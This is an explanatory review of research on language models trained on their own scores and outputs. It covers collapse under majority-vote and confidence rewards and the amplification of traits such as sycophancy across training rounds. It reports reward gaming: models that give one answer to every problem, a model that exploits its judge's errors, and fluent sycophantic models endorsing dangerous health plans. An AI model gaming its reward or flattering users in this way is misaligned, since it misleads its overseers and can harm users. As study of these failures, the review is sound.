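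*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds. To keep answers from getting longer, it chose the shortest answer with a score near the top as the winner and the longest with a score near the bottom as the loser. Progress had nearly stopped by the fourth round. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and then 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the scores were 23.2%, 26.3%, 28.2% and 27.3%, with a margin of error of about two points.

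Without the length rule, the fourth round gave a higher raw win rate (36.1%, versus 35.4% with the rule) but a lower length-adjusted one (34.7% versus 35.5%). This is a small case of over-optimisation, because the extra length raised the score without improving the answers.

The paper attributes the plateau to the judge, which received no training after the start. On 170 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 started at 56.5% and was then 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0%, so the improvement Yuan and colleagues saw didn't reappear. But agreement rose from 55.2% to 64.4% on pairs the judge had picked itself, as the best and worst of seven answers.

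As a remedy, the paper had the same model compare pairs of its own judgements and trained it on the ones it preferred. This raised the final results to 39.4% and 29.1%, but it also inflated the scores the model gave. By the second round, the model preferred the judgement with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' loops, the gap between generation and verification almost vanished within two or three rounds.

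### Rewards for confidence and agreement

In March 2026, He et al. published the most thorough study of longer runs. They divide a model's rewards for its own answers into those based on confidence in a single answer and those based on agreement among several. They argue that both kinds sharpen the model's initial distribution, and they analyse majority voting in detail.

Under reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, a vote multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that answer has probability $p$ before the round, a fully trained round gives it

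$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

As an example, suppose a model faces two problems, each with one right answer and one wrong one. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. With $\beta = 1$ and enough samples for the vote to find the more common answer, the probability of the right answer changes as follows.

| Round | Right answer starts at 60% | Right answer starts at 40% |
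|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The average reward over the two problems rises from 0.6 to 0.996, but average accuracy stays at 50% in every round. Repeated rounds raise accuracy only if more problems are like the first than like the second.

Voting picks the most common answer, so the right answer can win with 30% of the samples if ten different wrong answers have 7% each. Voting therefore works well when errors are scattered, but badly when a misconception keeps producing the same wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

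He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to one, with the remaining error multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ in each fully trained round. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result and warned that the process locks in a wrong answer just as firmly as a right one. If training on one problem did not affect the others, the accuracy of single answers would rise to the share of problems on which the original model's majority answer was right, and then stop improving.

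A majority vote uses a limited number of samples, so it sometimes picks the model's less common answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling noise from the error that occurs when the model's most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the noise. If the model splits 60/40 between two answers, the less common one wins 32% of five-sample votes and about 5% of 63-sample votes. The larger vote therefore makes success more likely on a problem the model initially gets right 60% of the time, and failure more likely on one it initially gets right 40% of the time.

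Chance in the early rounds can also decide which answer dominates. With five samples per round and $\beta = 1$, the answer that starts at 60% ends up dominant in about 73% of runs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the stage at which correct answers disappear from the samples, after which a vote can no longer reward them.

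### Rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the answer key. Later, the model over-optimised the vote reward, which kept rising while accuracy on the test sets fell. The vote's rewards also agreed with the answer key less often.

One study tested whether better settings would prevent collapse by varying the training temperature, batch size, divergence penalty and number of samples across five kinds of reward. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even with the most stable settings combined, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The study covered many settings but mostly one small model, so it doesn't prove that collapse is inevitable for every model.

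The rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What raises it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
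| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetition |

The probability reward favours short answers, as likelihood did in Huang and colleagues' tests. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. For example, if the token probabilities in a 100-token answer have a geometric average of 90%, adding 100 repeated tokens at 99.9% each raises that average to about 95%, although the added text is worthless.

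*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar failures on two mathematics datasets. Its entropy-trained model repeated a small set of tokens until it hit the length limit. Its majority-vote model produced short outputs. That model's accuracy improved briefly and then fell almost to zero, a faster decline than He and colleagues found.

### One answer for every problem

Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately can explain why accuracy levels off, but not why it falls to almost zero, because problems with a correct majority answer should stay correct. But the problems share one set of weights, so training can also teach the model a single answer to all of them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a majority vote rewards only agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward. Giving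 the same answer every time can be easier to learn than mathematics.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per problem roughly doubled its average accuracy on three unseen competition sets at the peak, whichever of three training sets was used. On two of the training sets, the peak was about as high as with an answer key. On DAPO, the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the self-score and the divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

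*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports such a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which came to answer "1" to practically every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer is 1. The model over-optimised its reward and narrowed its outputs to almost a single answer. This also breaks the assumption in He and colleagues' proof that the majority answer stays the same, since a model that was right on 44% of samples can't have started with "1" as its most common answer on every problem. Their theorem describes the early sharpening, but the final collapse also depends on the weights being shared across problems.

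A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers received full reward because every sample gave 0.

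As a control, Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's majority votes and trained against them as fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with votes updated during training, and performance was about the same. The model can change updated labels by changing its answers, but when labels are fixed, answering "1" to everything earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. Training on the third of problems on which the model's answers initially agreed most also delayed collapse, even over three passes through the data.

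Because all problems share the model's weights, training on some can also improve the answers to others. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced majority-vote reinforcement learning on unlabelled test questions, reports that the trained model can exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy. This would be impossible if training on each problem changed only the answers to that problem.

### What happens to individual problems

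He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH problems for 100 epochs, rewarding a high average log-probability. Training corrected the model's greedy answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

The result depended on whether the highest-scoring sample was usually correct. It was usually correct on the two problems that improved, even though greedy decoding gave a wrong answer at the start. On the problem that got worse, the highest-scoring sample kept switching between right and wrong answers.

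A second test used six training problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. However, these same two problems had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening. The test shows that sharpening spreads from one problem to another, but not how often this helps.

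A larger version of the experiment is more convincing. He et al. selected 32 training problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and made up at least 40% of 64 samples. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, none of the labels was correct. Accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved, and the model didn't collapse, which was typical of runs on so few problems.

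The training answers were wrong, so the model can't have improved by learning them. It may have learned to finish its solutions and present them in the required format, or to give its most likely answer more consistently on problems where that answer was already right. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from confidence rewards to format. As with the training on gibberish, better test accuracy doesn't show that the training answers were good.

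### Predicting the collapse

If collapse depends on how well the original model's confidence matches correctness, we should be able to learn something about the model from when it collapses. He et al. define the *model collapse step* as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards assigned by the vote match the true rewards.

Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later in self-scored training gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. The step at which a model collapsed predicted those gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring this step for all seven models took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with the answer key.

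The collapse steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. These form two groups, so a strong correlation could reflect little more than the difference between the weak and strong models. Computing the measure also takes an answer key, because it compares the vote's rewards with true rewards, although He et al. describe it as needing no correct answers. A practical version would have to detect collapse another way, such as by checking whether unrelated problems get the same answer.

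### A judge prompt that held up

He and colleagues also tried a judge prompt on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. They classify this as an external reward because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the expression. Here it counts as a self-score because the model makes the judgment.

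The judge prompt worked much better than an entropy reward for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, apparently because the model had begun to exploit the judge's mistakes. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judge prompts, but the base model succeeded with only one of them.

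The evidence that performance rises and then falls is therefore strongest for rewards based on confidence and agreement. A judge prompt can stay useful for longer when answers are easy to check and the model knows how to check them. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, though, and the inflated scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* show that judge prompts can lose their usefulness on open-ended tasks.

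### A guarantee of consistency

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, published a month or so before He and colleagues' study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that repeated self-rewarding converges reliably and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. The self-score is again the current model's own log-probability. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the final model's most likely answer to task $x$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ training examples each, the share of tasks on which that answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

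$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the original model's coverage coefficient. The term $A$ stays constant across rounds, while $B_T$ shrinks with each round. Using four times as many examples at least halves the bound, because of the $n^{1/2}$ in the denominator. The theorem needs several assumptions.

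- The best solution to each round's training objective is among the models that training can produce.
- The model's top answer has a probability of at least $c$ on every task, in every round.
- The top answer always beats the runner-up by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.
- The penalty weight $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The last assumption allows very large steps. With $n = 10{,}000$, it permits $\beta = 0.01$. One exactly fitted round then raises all the probabilities to the 101st power and rescales them, which turns a 60/40 split into practically 100/0.

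Despite the exponential decay, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence on any task in any round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the term that decays is never larger than the term that remains. The remaining term can be large for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, $c$ is about 0.003%, and even with $\gamma\delta = 1$ the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds roughly 38,000.

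The paper also proves a limit on what a single round can achieve. In the worst case, the share of tasks on which the model's confidence in its top answer stays low is at least proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the number of possible models.

This is consistent with He and colleagues, because the theorem measures the model's confidence in its own top answer, not whether that answer is correct. On the problem where the right answer starts at 40%, both predict that the model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer, which is success by the theorem's measure and failure by He and colleagues'. The theorem's target, $y_T^*$, is the final model's top answer, which may differ from the original model's.

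The interpretations do conflict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* calls its result "a theoretical safeguard against model collapse" that keeps a flawed model from amplifying its biases. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because a model that gives the same output to every question is perfectly consistent and would satisfy the bound.

### A model of the plateau

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how gains level off without collapse. The paper treats the model as both a solver, which gives one answer, and a verifier, which picks the best of several. It measures the uncertainty of each as the average negative log-probability of the chosen answers, and takes lower uncertainty as greater ability.

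If $U_s$ is the solver's uncertainty, $U_v$ the verifier's and $G = U_s - U_v$ the gap between them, the model assumes

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

In these equations, $\beta$ is the verifier's rate of improvement and has nothing to do with the divergence penalty. The solver improves faster than the verifier ($\alpha > \beta$), so the gap shrinks and progress slows. The gap approaches $G_\infty = b/k$, which need not be zero, and the solver's total improvement is

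$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

where $G_0$ is the initial gap. If the verifier never improves and the gap closes completely, the solver gains exactly the initial gap. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice as much.

Sun and colleagues ran ten epochs of self-training on several small models. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% in competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. In another experiment, a model with about a billion parameters had a fitted decay rate of 0.244 per epoch. At that rate, half of the eventual gain comes within three epochs and about 91% within ten.

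They then replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Final accuracy in competition mathematics rose by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, but on GSM8K it hardly changed or fell slightly. Whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout made little difference. This fits the idea that the verifier limits the gains, at least where the outside model is clearly better.

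Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are a fitted description, and they don't derive the equations from how neural networks learn. A smooth curve with adjustable constants will often fit ten measurements well. The equations also can't produce a rise followed by a fall, so fitting them to the early epochs can suggest where gains will level off but can't predict a later collapse. Tracking the model's uncertainty wouldn't reveal a collapse either, because uncertainty keeps falling as a model learns to give the same answer to everything.

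## Does the loop amplify a model's personality, beliefs and style?

Long runs of self-scored training can end with the model giving the same answer to every mathematics problem. Such training might also exaggerate a model's tone and opinions, so that a slightly flattering model becomes a fawning one after enough rounds. A *trait* is a measurable tendency of this kind, and *amplification* means that the trait grows stronger from round to round.

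An amplified trait also appears in answers to new prompts, which distinguishes amplification from memorisation. Amplification is over-optimisation if the score rewards the trait but the answers don't improve, and narrowing if the trait displaces other ways of answering.

### What happens when learners teach learners

Research on how human languages change produced a prediction long before anyone trained a chatbot on its own answers. In *iterated learning*, each learner in a chain learns from what the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior $P(h)$ over hypotheses, such as possible languages, and after seeing data $d$ it holds the posterior

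$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Suppose that each learner samples one hypothesis from its posterior and uses it to produce data for the next. If the hypotheses in one generation follow the prior, the data follow $P(d)$, and the hypotheses in the next generation follow

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)\sum_d P(d \mid h) = P(h)$$

So if one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, the next generation's do too. If learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other, every chain also converges to the prior, whatever the first learner believed, because the first learner's data enter the chain only once while the prior affects every generation.

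The outcome changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. In an example from Griffiths and Kalish, two languages, A and B, have one word each. Speakers of A and B use the word the same way for half of all objects and differently for the other half, and they make a mistake 5% of the time. Each learner has a 60% prior for A and hears about a single object. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows the chance that a learner speaks A when the first speaker in the chain speaks B.

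| Generation | Learners sample | Learners pick the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| Long run | 60% | 95% |

When the languages agree on an object, the data can't distinguish them, so a learner that maximises always picks A, the language its prior favours. A learner taught by a speaker of B therefore ends up with A 52.5% of the time, while a learner taught by a speaker of A ends up with B only 2.5% of the time. In the long run, 95% of learners speak A for any prior on A between 50% and 95%, so a tiny preference has the same effect as a strong one. A chain of maximisers thus exaggerates the learners' preferences, whereas a chain of samplers reproduces them at their original strength.

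For a language model, the prior corresponds to the original model, including all its habits. If each round restarts from the original model, every generation has the same prior, as the theorem requires. In continual training, each generation starts from the model trained in the previous round, so the prior changes and the theorem no longer applies.

Iterated learning seems to conflict with the earlier result that training on unselected samples changes nothing. That result assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit, whereas a learner with limited data falls back partly on its prior. Suppose the original model shows a trait in a share $p_0$ of its answers, and its old habits weigh as much as $a$ training examples. After training on $n$ answers with trait share $p$, the expected new share is

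$$p' = \frac{n\,p + a\,p_0}{n + a}$$

Each round keeps a fraction $n/(n+a)$ of the excess over $p_0$. With $a = 20$, about 5% of the excess remains after six rounds of 30 examples, and about 89% after six rounds of 1,000. A trait planted in the model would fade quickly with small training sets and slowly with large ones, and would not grow on average in either case.

### Do language models sample or maximise?

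Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains of prompts in which each prompt used GPT-4's previous answer, without training the model. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a man's lifespan from his current age. The next prompt gave a random age between 1 and that prediction, and each chain ran for 12 rounds. The sampling temperature was 1 because the theory assumes that answers are sampled. The distribution of predictions settled after about two rounds, and it should be GPT-4's prior about lifespans.

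In another task, GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, which was then used to generate the next ten flips. The chains began at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, but most ended near 0% or 100%. This looks like amplification, but it could also be convergence to a prior that favours lopsided coins, which earlier studies had found in people. Drift is a third possibility, because with only ten flips per round, even a learner that copied the frequencies exactly would lose about 72% of the variety in 12 rounds.

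*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to extend the theory to self-training. It adds a step between learning and teaching in which a task or filter rules out some hypotheses, and it assumes that each generation picks the most probable hypothesis that remains. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the chain eventually puts all its probability on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among those the filter allows.

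Ren and colleagues first tested this with copies of a model that learned only from their prompts. Each copy saw examples of objects that might switch on a light, inferred a rule, and generated examples for the next copy. Over successive copies, uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero, and fell faster at lower temperatures. They also planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the evidence for the true rule was weak, five of six versions of the prompt led the chain of copies to conclude that the screen doesn't switch on the light.

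Fewer errors accumulated with filtering. Without it, the final rule from an older version of GPT-3.5 fit on average 4.8 of the eight examples that started the chain. This rose to 7.0 when the model checked its own rules and 7.7 when an exact program checked them. Self-checking worked well here, probably because comparing a rule with eight examples is easy.

In a test that did change the weights, Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on its own answers. The answers grew longer as their win rate against the starting model rose. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stronger demand for brevity made the answers less helpful. The judge was a separate language model, so the experiment shows the effect of an outside judge's preferences and provides little evidence about self-scoring.

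Amplification is not inevitable when a model keeps learning from its own samples, although Ren and colleagues describe it that way. The proof requires learners that pick the most probable hypothesis. A chain of learners that instead sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability only returns to its prior. Which kind of learner a language model resembles depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Fine-tuning finds a single set of weights, which looks like picking the most probable hypothesis. But one set of weights can represent "bulleted lists in 20% of answers", and a model that learns this frequency accurately has not exaggerated it. Exaggeration requires the model to commit to one option, for instance by treating a few cheerful examples as evidence that it should always be cheerful.

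### Ten generations of recycled text

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory at a larger scale, with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, they had the current model write 50,000 passages at a temperature of 0.8, with the least likely tokens cut off, and then trained the original base model on those passages to produce the next generation. They compared keeping all the passages, a random 70%, and the 70% with the highest quality scores.

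The quality scores came from LLaMA-2-13B, a separate and larger model. It rated each passage by whether a reader could recover information from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Because this filter brought in information from outside the loop, its success can't show that a model's own scores would work.

The main measure was compositional systematicity, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. A related test checked whether the model could interpret new combinations of familiar parts. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B.

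| | Generation 0 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Systematicity, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| New combinations, no filter | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| New combinations, quality filter | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With the random filter, systematicity ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter, so discarding text helped only when the discarded text was worse. The early rise fits an account from research on human language in which repeated learning first makes a language more regular and then, unless speakers also need to be understood, makes it too simple to express much. Guo and colleagues argue that removing noise doesn't fully explain the rise, because systematicity also rose when they started from artificially regular text, though only from 0.52 to 0.54.

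The models also lost rare forms first. Without a filter, the least common quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less frequent without a filter and 15% less frequent with the quality filter. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared after about four generations on average, compared with nearly nine for basic sentence patterns.

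This narrowing changes style, because text with fewer rhetorical questions and irregular verbs reads differently. Some of it probably has a simpler explanation than iterated learning theory, since sampling at a temperature of 0.8 sharpens the distribution every round, even with restarts. A run at 1.0 still rose and fell, but more slowly. The study measured linguistic structure, however, and a model can lose rare verbs without becoming more sycophantic.

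### Seven planted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* addresses personality directly. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits:

- *bliss*, a mystical and gushing tone
- *lucky*, a superstitious optimism
- *hopelessness*
- *sycophancy*
- *misanthropy*
- *misalignment*, trained with examples of reckless financial advice
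- pessimism about the shares of the chip company NVIDIA

For each trait, training the original model on a small set of examples produced a "seed model" with that trait. The seed model then generated the training data for the first round, the resulting model generated the data for the second, and so on. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to 12 open questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth on.

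The study used three training methods.

1. **Fine-tuning on chat answers.** The model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and Roe and colleagues trained the original model on the answers.
2. **Training on documents.** The model continued neutral opening phrases into free text, imitating the way model-written text gets into later training data. This method also restarted from the original model in each round.
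3. **Preference training.** DPO taught the model to prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's, usually starting each round from the previous round's model.

With the first two methods, traits mostly held steady or faded. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's bliss score barely changed when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some settings the trait persisted for 20 rounds without growing. Smaller training sets gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew strongly in a model seeded with 24 examples but faded almost to zero by the sixth round in one seeded with 26. In document training, 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) amplified a trait.

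Even that may be an overestimate, because taking the highest score from several late rounds makes a 15-point rise by chance more likely. A manual check of one apparent bliss case was also inconclusive. On the other hand, a seed model that already scored above 85 could not rise by 15 points.

### Rerunning the cases that amplified

Roe and colleagues repeated several amplifying chat runs ten times each with new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, amplification recurred in none of ten runs for one lucky setting and in five of ten for one sycophancy setting. Results also differed between traits across the wider set of reruns.

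| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Some decline was likely whatever the cause, because the researchers chose these settings after seeing them amplify. The last column may also understate how often amplification happens. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples pushed the trait score past 5, 16 past 40, and 18 past 80. Because the score rose so steeply, retraining on the same examples often produced a seed model that barely had the trait, leaving nothing to amplify.

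Hopelessness is the clear exception, since it grew again in two thirds of the reruns that kept the seed model. The steep response to seed examples may explain why. If a few extra examples can turn a mildly hopeless model into an extremely hopeless one, a seed model near the threshold can produce just enough hopeless answers to make the next model extremely hopeless, while one slightly below it produces too few and the trait disappears. The model would then be behaving like a learner that maximises, at least with training sets of a few dozen answers. This would also explain why the trait either rose sharply or disappeared at neighbouring settings, but Roe and colleagues didn't test it.

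### Preference training was different

Continual preference training reliably amplified traits. Roe and colleagues planted each trait in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 preference pairs, then trained on 40 to 160 new pairs per round. The lucky and bliss scores rose across a wide range of settings, reaching the maximum in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all.

When each round restarted from the original model, the amplification mostly disappeared. It returned only with a constant learning rate and a much larger training set, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round. Document training without restarts produced no amplification in the one model tested, so continual training wasn't enough by itself.

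In these preference runs, Roe and colleagues labelled every answer from the newest model as the winner and every answer from the original model as the loser, without judging the answers. They meant this to represent users who consistently like the latest version best. The experiment therefore shows the effect of such a preference, but not whether a model scoring its own answers would have the same preference, because the study did not include self-scoring.

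### The cost in coherence

Amplifying a trait usually damaged the text. The lucky model trained on chat answers nearly reached the maximum trait score, but by then its responses were mostly repeated emojis. A hopeless Llama model repeated apologies, and a misaligned model trained on documents wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural protection, since nobody would release such a model.

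The protection is weaker for sycophancy. The amplified models fell into a template of escalating praise, but they stayed fluent while endorsing plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils, so a check for garbled text would not flag those answers.

Under preference training, GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores also stayed fairly high, although the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth round. The models' next-token choices at first became more varied as the trait grew. Variety fell sharply only in the three runs that also became incoherent. A trait can therefore grow well before the usual signs of narrowing appear, as in the two-style example.

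### Why copying fades and preference compounds

Fine-tuning on a model's answers trains the next model to show a trait as often as those answers do. If the seed model shows a trait in 40% of its answers, the target is 40%. When training restarts from the original model, imperfect learning leaves the result closer to that model. Preference training instead teaches the difference between two sets of answers, so it can make a trait stronger or weaker than it is in either set.

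The DPO loss makes this precise. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_{t-1}$ the newest one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from which the round starts. If all winners come from $\pi_{t-1}$ and all losers from $\pi_0$, the loss has the exact solution

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the newest model gives an answer more often than the original did, the ratio for that answer is above one, so training makes it even more likely. We can treat the trait as a yes-or-no property and let $L$ be its log-odds under the newest model minus its log-odds under the original. Continual training sets $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_{t-1}$, so each round multiplies $L$ by $1 + 1/\beta$. Restarting sets $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_0$, so each round multiplies $L$ by $1/\beta$.

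The experiments used values of $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4, so $1/\beta$ was at least 2.5, and an exact fit would have amplified the traits even with restarts. The traits mostly weren't amplified, presumably because one pass over at most 160 pairs ends far from the exact solution.

A simpler explanation fits the results better. Suppose each round of training is only long enough to raise the trait by 0.5 in log-odds from its starting level. From an original level of 10%, six continual rounds add up to 3.0 and raise the trait to about 69%. With restarts, every round starts at 10% and ends at about 15%. More data or a higher learning rate would make each step larger, which matches the one setting where the trait grew despite restarts. On this reading, restarting protects a model only if each round of training is short.

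The traits also grew in a version of the experiment where the losing outputs came from the model of two rounds earlier instead of the original model. In this setup, each round extends the change made by the previous one, so a trait that has started to rise keeps rising.

A self-scored loop has no such built-in direction, because the same model produces both the winner and the loser. The trait grows only if the judge gives higher scores to samples that show it, as in the earlier calculation with lists and prose. This could happen if the judge scores its own most typical style higher, or if it scores confident or warm answers higher even when they are no better.

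### Evidence that existing biases can grow

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found a growing bias in a setting where Roe and colleagues would lead us to expect little growth. Wang repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of political text, and its output leaned increasingly to the right. The lean kept growing even when countermeasures limited the general decline in quality, and the lean and the decline were linked to different groups of neurons. GPT-2 is small and old, but the result suggests that we shouldn't rely on incoherent output to reveal such a bias.

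Iterated learning could reconcile the two studies. Roe and colleagues planted extreme traits that the original models mostly lacked, so the traits faded as the models returned to their priors. If GPT-2 already leaned further right than the text at the start of the chain, a return to its prior would look like steady amplification. Nobody has established that this happened. Still, the low rate of amplification for planted traits may not hold for a model's existing leanings, which matter more in an ordinary self-training loop.

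### Training a character on purpose

Developers can also use the loop to strengthen traits they want. In 2024, Anthropic described a process it calls character training. Its researchers chose a set of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and its model Claude wrote several responses to messages relevant to those traits. Claude then ranked its own responses by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic used the rankings to train it.

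This is a judge-prompt self-score with amplification as its goal. It avoids one weakness of self-scoring, because deciding whether a reply sounds curious is much easier than deciding whether a proof is correct. But training can still over-optimise the score. If the judge gives high marks to replies that announce their curiosity, the model will learn to announce it more often without necessarily becoming more curious. The ranking can't show whether the description was good, so people still have to check how each trait affects behaviour.

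*Open Character Training*, an open version of the method, followed in 2025 and trained three openly available models on 11 characters, ranging from humorous and caring to malevolent. In the first stage, a separate teacher model playing the character wrote the preferred answers, so this isn't a clean test of self-ranking. The trained model generated its own training data only afterwards, as reflections on its character and conversations with itself.

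### Did Claude 3 Opus strengthen its own values?

In safety experiments, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, showed unusually strong concern about causing harm and often explained its good intentions without being asked. Some observers suggest that these explanations helped form its character during reinforcement learning, though this idea is speculative. A model that writes about caring for others is likely to continue in a way that fits those words. If training then rewards the whole response, it strengthens both the explanation and the concern behind it, and later samples contain more of each.

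The objection is that a habit present in nearly every response appears in penalised responses as well as rewarded ones, so training would sometimes strengthen it and sometimes weaken it, with no clear overall effect. Similarly, in the two-style example, a style with an even chance of winning kept its share. The habit can grow only if responses that contain it score better than other responses to the same prompt.

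That could happen if the reward model gave higher scores to moral language, which would explain the result with little need for the feedback hypothesis. It could also happen if stating good motives led to better answers, which is closer to the original hypothesis. Both the hypothesis and the objection remain untested. Telling them apart would require comparing the rewards from that training run for responses to the same prompt with and without talk of motives.

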